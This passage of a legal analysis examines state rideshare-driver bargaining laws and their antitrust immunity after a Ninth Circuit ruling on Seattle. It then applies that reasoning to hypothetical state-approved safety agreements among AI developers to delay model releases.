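Seattle's Director had to decide how many trips a driver needed to complete for their signature to count. The states use a formula instead. Massachusetts's *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union* requires each company to report the drivers who completed at least five rides in the past six months. The state labor board combines the reports, finds the median number of rides, and treats everyone above the median as an "active" driver. Only active drivers' signatures count toward recognition.

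| | Massachusetts | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides in six months to be counted in the median | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Active drivers | Above the median | At or above the median | At or above the median |
| Support needed to get drivers' contact details | 5% of active drivers | 10% | 10% |
| Support needed for certification | 25% of active drivers | 30% | 30% |

Suppose 80,000 people in a state have given enough rides to be counted, and about 40,000 of them are active. A union would need about 10,000 signatures under the Massachusetts formula and 12,000 under those of California and Illinois. Seattle's rule, which required a majority of qualifying drivers, would have required just over 20,000. A union in Massachusetts can therefore win the right to negotiate for every driver, including those who drove too little to be counted, with signatures from an eighth of the counted drivers.

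The states offset these low thresholds with other rules. A union with signatures from less than a majority of drivers has to wait seven days before certification in Massachusetts and Illinois, and 30 days in California. If a rival organization shows enough support during the wait, the board holds an election. Drivers who want no union can also force an election, with signatures from 25 percent of active drivers in Massachusetts or 30 percent in California. A union that has passed the lower threshold can ask for an election too, and wins with a majority of the votes cast.

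Drivers vote again once there is an agreement, but the eligible voters are different. In Massachusetts and Illinois, anyone who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter (about eight a week) can vote on the terms. California leaves ratification to the union's own procedures. In all three states, a contract may bind an occasional driver who had no say in the union or the terms, which was one of the complaints in *Clark v. City of Seattle*.

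### One Massachusetts agreement, from certification to binding rule

Suppose the hypothetical company Harbor Rides also operates in Massachusetts, where it provides 3 percent of all rides and keeps $5 of a $20 fare. The labor board has certified a union, and every company in the industry has a duty to bargain with it. On January 15, 2027, the union, Uber and Lyft agree that no company may keep more than 20 percent of a fare. Harbor Rides objects because it would have to give up a dollar on every $20 ride.

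The objection does not stop the agreement. If the companies have not formed an association to bargain for them, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bargaining, Impasse resolution procedures, and final determination by the Secretary of Labor* (2024) requires approval from at least two companies that together have at least 80 percent of the market. Uber and Lyft easily meet both conditions in this example.

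The union then puts the terms to a vote of drivers with 100 trips in the previous quarter. If most voters reject them, the parties go back to bargaining. Suppose the drivers approve them on February 12. The 20 percent limit still has no legal force, and the statute calls the terms "negotiated recommendations".

The union submits the recommendations to the Secretary of Labor the same day. The union, the companies and the drivers have up to 30 days, until March 14 at the latest, to comment. This is Harbor Rides' first chance to put its objection to a public official. The Secretary then has 60 days, until May 13, to approve or disapprove the recommendations.

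The state can reject the agreement at this stage, however large the majority of companies and drivers that supports it. If the Secretary disapproves, the Secretary may describe the amendments that would win approval, and the parties may respond. If the Secretary approves, the limit binds every company, including Harbor Rides, for up to three years.

If market conditions change while the terms are in effect, the Secretary may hear comments and modify the terms. A company or union can challenge the Secretary's decision in court, but judges may overturn it only if it is arbitrary and capricious.

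Harbor Rides would have been better off in Seattle, where it would have negotiated its own contract with its own drivers' representative. In California, it might also have avoided being bound by an agreement that larger companies negotiated. AB 1340 covers only the largest companies, added in order of size until their combined share reaches 95 percent of rides. If Uber and Lyft together reach that share, smaller companies can choose whether to adopt the agreement. A company that later grows into the covered group is bound immediately.

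### If the two sides cannot agree

In Massachusetts, either side can ask for a mediator if there is no agreement 180 days after certification. If mediation has not worked 30 days after the parties receive a list of mediators, either side can ask for an arbitrator. Before an arbitrator is appointed, drivers with 100 trips in the previous quarter must choose between arbitration and removing the union, so a union that seeks arbitration risks being removed. The arbitrator's terms go to the Secretary, as a negotiated agreement does.

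Illinois allows 210 days after certification, plus 60 more for mediation, without a vote on the union's future. The arbitrator can settle every mandatory bargaining subject, including pay, with the Department of Labor's approval.

California's arbitrator has less power because of Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that made app-based drivers contractors and set minimum pay for them. The legislature said in AB 1340 that the measure limits the state's ability to impose some terms through binding arbitration. An arbitrator can therefore settle matters such as paid leave, deactivation appeals and what drivers are told about each fare, but can only recommend pay above the minimum. If the companies reject the recommendation, the union can submit the binding terms to the board without it.

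Any pay increase in California will need the consent of the two largest companies and of companies with at least 80 percent of rides. That protects Uber and Lyft from an imposed price. But it also means competing companies will always have agreed to the price, so only the board's review distinguishes their agreement from an ordinary private one.

### Bargaining by late 2026

Massachusetts is the furthest along. The state labor agency certified the App Drivers Union on May 22, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*. The union represents drivers for Uber, Lyft and the smaller companies Via, Silver Ride and UZURV. Its principal officer told Axios that it represented more than 70,000 people, but the union told the Dorchester Reporter that the talks would cover about 100,000.

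Talks began in August. Solis (2026) reported in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* that by November 17 the two sides had tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration but disagreed about what should happen before a company deactivates a driver. The union said the apps had locked out drivers who shared a name with someone else, or who failed a photo check after shaving. Lyft said drivers should have "meaningful recourse" but that it had to be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns. The two sides had not yet discussed pay.

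Drivers rallied in Boston that day. Union leaders complained that the companies were not treating the talks as urgent (Adame 2026, *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages*). Besides higher pay, the union wanted more openness about how the apps make decisions and limits on driverless taxis (Forry 2026, *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract*).

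The 180-day point came the next day, November 18, when either side could first ask for a mediator. Neither appears to have announced a request by late November, and Solis had expected negotiations to continue for at least several weeks. Even if one side had asked on November 18, the 30 days for mediation would have run until December 18, and the drivers would still have had to vote before any arbitration.

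In California, the state board certified the California Gig Workers Union on September 9, 2026. Later that month, Leathley (2026) reported in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* that the union planned to survey drivers about their priorities before bargaining. Unless both sides ask for it sooner, mediation cannot start until 210 days after the first request to negotiate, which means April 2027 at the earliest.

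Illinois was the last of the three states to start. Its law, HB 5090, does not count signatures from before it took effect, so a union there must collect all of its signatures after that date. The law also gives companies a reason to reach an agreement. As long as they comply with it in good faith, the law treats them as meeting many state labor laws, including those on minimum wages, sick leave and workers' compensation. That protection lapses after five years unless the Department of Labor has approved an agreement by then.

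### Whether the laws earn immunity

An opponent would probably begin with the immunity clauses. If a court treated them as the Ninth Circuit treated Washington's "without liability" clause, it would ignore the words "to the fullest extent possible" and examine what the rest of the statute does.

The rest of each statute does much to establish state policy. All three laws identify the market, the parties, the subjects of bargaining and the form of joint action. The Seattle ruling governs only AB 1340, which seems about as explicit as a statute can be and comes close to meeting even the panel's demand for express permission to fix prices. It authorizes drivers and companies to negotiate "compensation" through industry-wide agreements and states that doing so reduces competition.

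The policy has limits, though, and bargaining could go past them. If Uber and Lyft promised the App Drivers Union to restrict driverless taxis, they would be limiting a rival way of carrying passengers. Massachusetts authorized bargaining over drivers' "terms and conditions of work". A court that followed *Phoebe Putney* or the Seattle ruling could easily decide that a restriction on driverless cars belonged to another market. (The union may be aiming this demand at legislators and not at the companies.)

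The better argument against the laws is that the states' review is too limited. No official has to attend the talks, in which competing companies may spend months discussing what they pay drivers. The state sees only the finished agreement and, in Massachusetts and Illinois, has 60 days to judge it after receiving any comments. The reviewers are labor agencies administering laws meant to encourage bargaining, so they may be reluctant to reject a deal that took a year to reach. The Massachusetts Secretary does not have to let passengers comment, even though they may end up paying for the agreement.

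The standards for state review are also loose. Supporters of the Massachusetts law described the Secretary's role as "a final fairness review" in OnLabor's *Massachusetts creates new state model for rideshare collective bargaining*. An agreement that is fair to a union and two companies could still raise fares or harm a small competitor like Harbor Rides. California tells its reviewer to look for anticompetitive effects, but only for effects "beyond those contemplated by this act", and the act does not say how much harm it contemplates. Illinois does not provide for a comment period or require the state to explain an approval.

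Most of these weaknesses concern the quality of regulation, which the supervision test does not cover. On paper, all three laws meet the test's fixed requirements. They also avoid the flaw that defeated the title insurers' immunity claim, which was that their rates took effect if the state did nothing. Under the new laws, an agreement has no force until the state approves it, so an overworked agency that missed its deadline would delay a contract rather than allow it to take effect.

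*Parker* also supports the states, since the Supreme Court treated the raisin program as the state's own act even though growers had helped to write it. Massachusetts seems to have followed that model when it called the private agreement a recommendation and the Secretary's decision the "final determination". These labels match a procedure in which the state makes the last decision and can later change the terms, as the raisin commission could, but they would not secure immunity if the Secretary simply approved every agreement submitted.

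California and Illinois provide weaker supervision after an agreement is approved. Their agreements run for three to five years, and under the approval provisions, the reviewer cannot reopen one that turns out badly. Illinois promises "ongoing supervision" in its statement of policy, but its section on agreements provides for approval at the start and for changes that both sides want. Seattle's Director, by contrast, could withdraw approval at any time. The Supreme Court's fixed requirements do not include such a power, so its absence probably would not defeat antitrust immunity. However, a judge who already had doubts about the review could count it against the state.

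Joint action that no official reviews is more exposed to antitrust liability. All three laws protect drivers' "concerted activities", a phrase that covers strikes in federal labor law. If thousands of drivers switched off their apps until Uber raised their pay, the state would not have approved the stoppage or the price they demanded. The stoppage would look much like the boycott by defense lawyers in Washington, D.C., that the Supreme Court condemned in 1990. Drivers could answer that it was part of a process the state had authorized and would end in an agreement the state would review, but they would risk failing the supervision test.

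The labor exemption would be a better defense for strikers because it does not depend on state supervision, which may be why Massachusetts and Illinois declared that it should apply. A state cannot widen a federal exemption by announcing its intent, so the declarations carry little weight. The First Circuit's decision on the Puerto Rican jockeys is more useful to Massachusetts drivers because it binds federal trial courts there, although a judge would have to decide whether it extends to workers who supply their own cars. The Ninth Circuit left the question open in the Seattle case, so California's drivers have less to rely on.

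Uber and Lyft are less likely to sue than they were in Seattle. According to Leathley, California legislators made a deal with the companies to pass the bargaining bill together with one that cut the insurance the companies had to carry for accidents with underinsured drivers. But the deal does not bind the Chamber of Commerce, smaller competitors or drivers who oppose the union. AB 1340's drafters evidently expected legal challenges from newcomers. If a company that has grown enough to join the covered group wins a court order against part of an agreement, the board must convene emergency negotiations within three business days. If those fail, the union or any company that did not object can cancel the whole agreement.

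No court appears to have ruled on an antitrust challenge to any of the three laws, and no agreement had reached a state reviewer by late November 2026. An opponent could sue over the text alone, as the Chamber did in Seattle, but the text is the strongest part of the laws' defense, so it would make more sense to wait for the first approval. If the Massachusetts Secretary collected data on fares and earnings, addressed the smaller companies' objections and explained why the agreed pay served the state's goals, a challenger would have a weak case. The case would be much stronger if the Secretary issued only a short letter of approval, even though the statute does not clearly require anything longer.

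## What the ruling implies for safety agreements between AI companies

On September 18, 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. No state had approved such an agreement, so state-action immunity does not protect the companies. A state could try to authorize one later, though, and the court hearing the subscribers' case must follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Seattle.

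### The lawsuit and the waiver request

The subscribers trace most of the alleged coordination to September 12, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI's progress for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals within hours. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

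*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites an earlier statement, which senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. They described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. That leaves them much to prove, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and an executive who praises a rival's proposal has not necessarily promised to carry it out. The July statement looks like a request to government, which competitors may make jointly. Evidence that the companies had made commitments to each other about training or release dates would help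 the plaintiffs much more. The court does not appear to have ruled on these questions yet.

Amodei wrote in his essay that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but, because of antitrust law, would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation. A waiver for conversations would not cover an agreement to slow down. If only the federal enforcement agencies issued it, subscribers could still sue.

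Congress could exempt safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt to create an AI exemption. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the administration was hostile to the companies' request for a broad exemption. "Moat-digging" is business slang for making it harder for newcomers to compete. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

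The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which brought the case against Seattle, asked antitrust experts in November 2026 how the law should treat rival AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public themselves. Another warned that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

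*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments, not only Congress and the federal agencies, can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. If a state approved a safety agreement between AI companies, the companies would need state-action immunity, which in California means satisfying the tests that Seattle failed. No court appears to have applied the Seattle ruling to AI developers, so the analysis below is inferred from the decision.

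### An agreement to delay releases

Suppose three rival developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, agree to have an outside laboratory run a shared test of whether an AI model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. No company may release a new model until the model passes, and if one company's model fails, the others hold back similar models until all three understand the problem. Alder's model fails on March 1. Birch has a similar model ready on April 1 but has to hold it back until June 1, when Alder's engineers have found the cause and both models pass.

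The companies have a reason to act together, because if Birch waited alone, Cedar could release first and take Birch's customers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in 2026 it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An open letter in 2023 had asked all developers to pause for six months, and none did.

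Birch's subscribers pay for two months of an older model. If a court values the missing improvement at $5 a month, each subscriber has lost $10, which antitrust law triples to $30. With ten million subscribers, damages would total $300 million. That calculation would not include the safety benefit, which goes largely to people who are not Birch's customers.

### Per se violation or rule of reason

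An agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is ordinarily a per se violation, like price fixing. Felstead warned that a court could treat a joint pause this way because the companies would be agreeing not to bring products to market.

The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead discussed a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that resembles the agreement between Alder, Birch and Cedar. In its voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. That raises little antitrust concern but gives nobody much assurance. A formal pact between the developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test still delays another company's product. Felstead pointed out that the features that make a pause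 work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Alder, Birch and Cedar could ask a court to apply the rule of reason. Companies in many industries develop safety standards together, and one of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought a standard-setting organization might handle AI safety within existing law. The shared test would probably qualify for this treatment because it gives buyers information and need not stop anyone from selling. The promise to wait is harder to defend. The comparison with sports leagues would not help, because Birch can release a model without Alder.

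Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to use safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. One of the Chamber's experts read the case as arguably barring courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Another thought the rule of reason could accommodate legitimate cooperation.

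Felstead allowed that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. The distinction is fair, since the owner of a badly designed building at least chose the engineer. But the engineers had also invoked public safety, so a company's lawyers could not safely count on leniency.

Unlike the Chamber in Seattle, Alder's subscribers would be suing over something the developers had done. They could win under either the per se rule or the rule of reason, though the rule of reason would require much more evidence. The developers would therefore want immunity whichever rule the court chose.

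### Whether California or New York has authorized it

A developer looking for state authority would probably start with California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. Both address the risk that the most advanced models could cause large-scale disasters.

Neither California's AI safety law nor the RAISE Act appears to authorize agreements between competitors. Shortly before California's legislature voted, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) said the bill "mandates reporting" and was more modest than one the governor had vetoed a year earlier. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, wrote that neither the vetoed California bill nor the draft RAISE Act required any particular safety measure. Both required companies to publish a plan and act reasonably to prevent disasters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,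 which covers state bills through June 2026, found that the measures that became law were modest and resembled what the industry already did.

Duties of this kind bind each company separately. Alder can publish its own plan and report its own accidents without consulting Birch. Under the Seattle panel's reasoning, the two laws therefore fall well short of a policy allowing joint delays. Washington had given its cities power over fares and entry and had mentioned federal antitrust law, and the panel still found that insufficient.

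Alder, Birch and Cedar could each write the same promise to wait into their published plans and then argue that state law obliged them to keep it. There would be no conspiracy if they had reached that wording independently, but the state's enforcement would not help them much if they had agreed on it. The arrangement would then be a hybrid restraint, like Washington's beer and wine pricing rules, because private companies would have set the important term.

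### From joint testing to joint delay

A state could go further and let developers "adopt common safety tests and share the results". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thought joint testing was one of the forms of cooperation that could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Alder and its rivals would then argue that a safety test is pointless if a company can fail it and release the model anyway, so the legislature must have meant to allow the delay too.

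Under the Seattle ruling, the developers would need express authority for the delay itself, though authority to test jointly would probably cover the time the test takes. If the laboratory needs two weeks and Alder holds its model back for those two weeks, the delay is a normal part of testing.

Birch's two-month wait is different because it follows from a separate promise about what happens after a rival's failure. A court could hold, as in the ambulance case *Medic Air*, that the wait was not a "necessary or reasonable consequence" of what the state had authorized. Developers can run a common test, publish the scores, and each decide separately what to do. Customers, insurers or regulators could use those scores even if nobody had promised to wait, which weakens the argument that testing is pointless without a joint delay.

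The developers would have one advantage over Seattle, because a model's safety test and its release date concern the same product and customers. A court would therefore have less reason to see two markets, and it could compare the statute to Mississippi's trucking law. But that law plainly displaced competition over rates, whereas a statute on common tests would not show that a state wanted less competition over release dates. The plaintiffs would have the better argument, though the case would be much closer if the statute required models to pass the tests before release.

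### Who could approve the delay

The supervision test would apply to Alder, Birch and Cedar because they are private companies. On the panel's reading, the reviewer would also have to be a state official, so California could not delegate the review to San Francisco, even though some of the companies have their headquarters there.

The outside laboratory is a private body, so it could not be the supervisor, however independent its scientists were. A public board on which engineers from the three companies held most of the seats would itself need state supervision, as North Carolina's dental board did. The state would need staff who understood the test, or paid advisers with no stake in the result.

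The supervisor would also have to review the agreement's terms, not just check that it mentioned safety. It might ask why the passing score was 90 percent rather than 80, whether a two-week delay would work as well as a two-month one, and whether a small developer could afford the test. If the test cost $2 million to run, the three companies could easily pay for it, but it might force a startup out of the market. A state official who approved the test without considering that effect would be doing little more than the Wisconsin officials who checked title insurers' arithmetic.

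A single approval might not be enough either, because the Ninth Circuit, quoting the Oregon hospital case, said officials must review "particular anticompetitive acts". If the agreement set a numerical passing score and an automatic delay, the state could judge both in advance. But Alder, Birch and Cedar would have to decide which models were "similar" to the one that failed, and when they understood the failure well enough to resume. Those decisions would keep Birch's product off the market, so a cautious state would review each one.

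A state that took 60 days to decide, as Massachusetts may for a drivers' contract, would finish on about May 1, but Birch's model was ready on April 1. If the companies waited together for the decision, they would already be coordinating a delay without approval. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* similarly criticizes federal review procedures for often taking months when researchers may need to act on a newly discovered risk immediately.

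A state could approve the general scheme in advance and give an official a few days to confirm or end each delay. The official would have to actually decide, based on the laboratory's evidence. If a delay continued unless the official objected, it would have the same flaw as the title insurers' rates.

### Three draft clauses

A legislature that wanted to permit the agreement might write one of these invented clauses:

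1. "Developers of advanced AI models shall take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm."
2. The same duty, followed by: "Developers may carry out this duty without liability under federal antitrust laws."
3. "Developers may agree to delay the release of AI models until they pass a common safety test. The state intends such agreements to displace competition over release dates. No delay takes effect until the Office of AI Safety has reviewed its terms and likely effects and approved it in writing. The Office may reject, change or end any delay."

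| Clause | Clear state policy | State supervision | Likely result under the Seattle ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty alone | None on joint action | None | No immunity |
| Safety duty with immunity | A wish to protect developers, but no restraint identified | None | No immunity |
| Authority for joint delays with state review | Yes | Yes on paper; depends on the Office's work | Immunity for approved delays |

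The safety duty alone would fail both tests. Each developer could obey it separately, so the clause gives no sign that the legislature had considered joint action. If the clause authorized every agreement that made AI safer, it would authorize too much. Alder, Birch and Cedar could all raise their subscription prices by $5 and say they were spending the money on safety research. The federal agencies used their hypothetical cartel of tire manufacturers to make the same objection to Seattle.

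The declaration of immunity resembles the clause in Washington's taxi statutes, and the Ninth Circuit would probably give it as little weight. It shows that the legislature wanted to protect developers from antitrust suits, but not which agreements it meant to cover. The rule that a state cannot grant immunity "by fiat" also applies more naturally here than it did in Seattle, because this declaration would excuse private companies directly, while Washington's clause was about regulation by cities. Adding the words "acting jointly" would improve the declaration slightly, but a court would still have to guess whether they meant sharing research, testing together or withholding products, and no official would review what the companies did.

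The clause on joint delays addresses both objections. It specifies the restraint, provides for displacing competition as the Massachusetts driver law does, and gives a state office a real veto. Immunity would still depend on how the Office used its powers, as it would for the driver agreements now under negotiation.

The clause would also protect only the conduct specified in it. Suppose the three developers agreed to stop both training and releasing new models. The clause covers release, and a court that distinguished fares from drivers' fees might well distinguish releasing a model from training one. This matters because Amodei's proposal concerned the pace of AI progress, not just release dates. A legislature that wanted to permit a pause in training would have to write that into the clause.

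The clause also would not cover pressure on outsiders. A fourth developer, Dogwood, could stay out of the agreement and release its model in April. If Alder and the others persuaded a cloud computing provider to cut Dogwood off, they would be organizing a boycott that the state had not authorized.

A legislature should be careful about copying the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a federal bill that two senators and two representatives introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill would protect joint delays aimed at certain serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before a delay began, according to a Just Security article by writers at an institute that advised on the bill. The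 department could ask a court to stop an abuse.

Congress can require notice instead of approval because it wrote the Sherman Act and can make exceptions to it, but a state cannot. If California only required developers to notify an official, who could then sue, nobody in state government would have to decide whether the delay was justified. Such a law would probably fail the supervision test, even though the federal version would work.

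### Limits of the comparison

Seattle's drivers would have bargained over pay, whereas Alder, Birch and Cedar would be agreeing to a delay. Both kinds of agreement are suspect under antitrust law, and neither immunity test depends on whether the restraint concerns price. The difference matters more for supervision. An official can compare drivers' pay with earnings in similar cities, but it is much harder to estimate what harm a two-month delay will prevent, especially if that harm is a disaster with a small but unknown probability.

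The link to safety is also closer than the one Seattle drew between drivers' pay and accidents, because delaying a model until it passes a weapons test addresses the danger directly. This makes it easier to argue that a legislature concerned with AI disasters would want such delays, but it does not permit competitors to arrange them together. The legislature might have preferred to order the delays itself or to let each developer decide.

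The part of the ruling about city supervision would hardly matter to a state that supervised developers itself. The panel's requirement of specific authorization matters more. Nothing in the panel's reasoning suggests that it would treat private companies more leniently, and it noted that courts look more closely when someone other than the state carries out the restraint.

The decision binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. New York is in the Second Circuit, so a judge there could read a New York statute more generously. But the developers do business in California, and the subscribers who sued in September chose a court there. Plaintiffs challenging an agreement that New York had approved might also sue in California, where a federal court would apply the Ninth Circuit's approach to New York's statute.

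An agreement approved by one state would also affect customers in other states. California's raisin program did too, since most of the crop left the state, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Parker*. An agreement to delay an AI model is a harder case, because a developer in Texas might rely on a California official's approval when agreeing to withhold a model from customers in Ohio. The Seattle ruling does not address that situation, and *Parker* rests on a state's authority over its own economy. California's approval also probably would not protect the companies from claims under another state's antitrust law. Feldman and colleagues claim that any state can make this cooperation legal, but that claim is best supported when the developers and their conduct are within the approving state.

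Federal politics may matter more than these doctrinal points. Albergotti reported in 2025 that the White House saw California's bill as another reason to block state regulation of AI. If Congress blocked such regulation, a state could lose the power to authorize the agreement, however carefully it had drafted its clause.

### A rule the state imposes itself

A state could avoid most of these problems by ordering the delay. Suppose California barred every developer from releasing a model above a certain capability level until the model passed a test that the state wrote and graded. Birch would wait because the law required it, without needing a promise from Alder. The restraint would be unilateral, like Berkeley's rent ceilings. Felstead made the same point about a federal statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

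Seattle and Washington took this route when they stopped trying to protect bargaining and set drivers' pay by law. Another advantage for AI is that Dogwood would have to wait along with everyone else. The developers could still lobby together for the rule and offer the state their own test as a draft.

A delay based on a test would require more of the state, which would have to write a good test and keep changing it as models improved. Legislatures have also shown limited interest in strict rules. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had gained little support. Developers abroad might ignore a delay whether or not it depended on a test. Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause included participation by leading developers in several countries, which a state can't order and a state-approved agreement can't guarantee.

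The legislature would also have to make the difficult decisions itself. If the statute required every model to pass "a test adopted by the leading developers", Alder, Birch and Cedar would choose the questions and the passing score, and they would again need a state official to review those choices.
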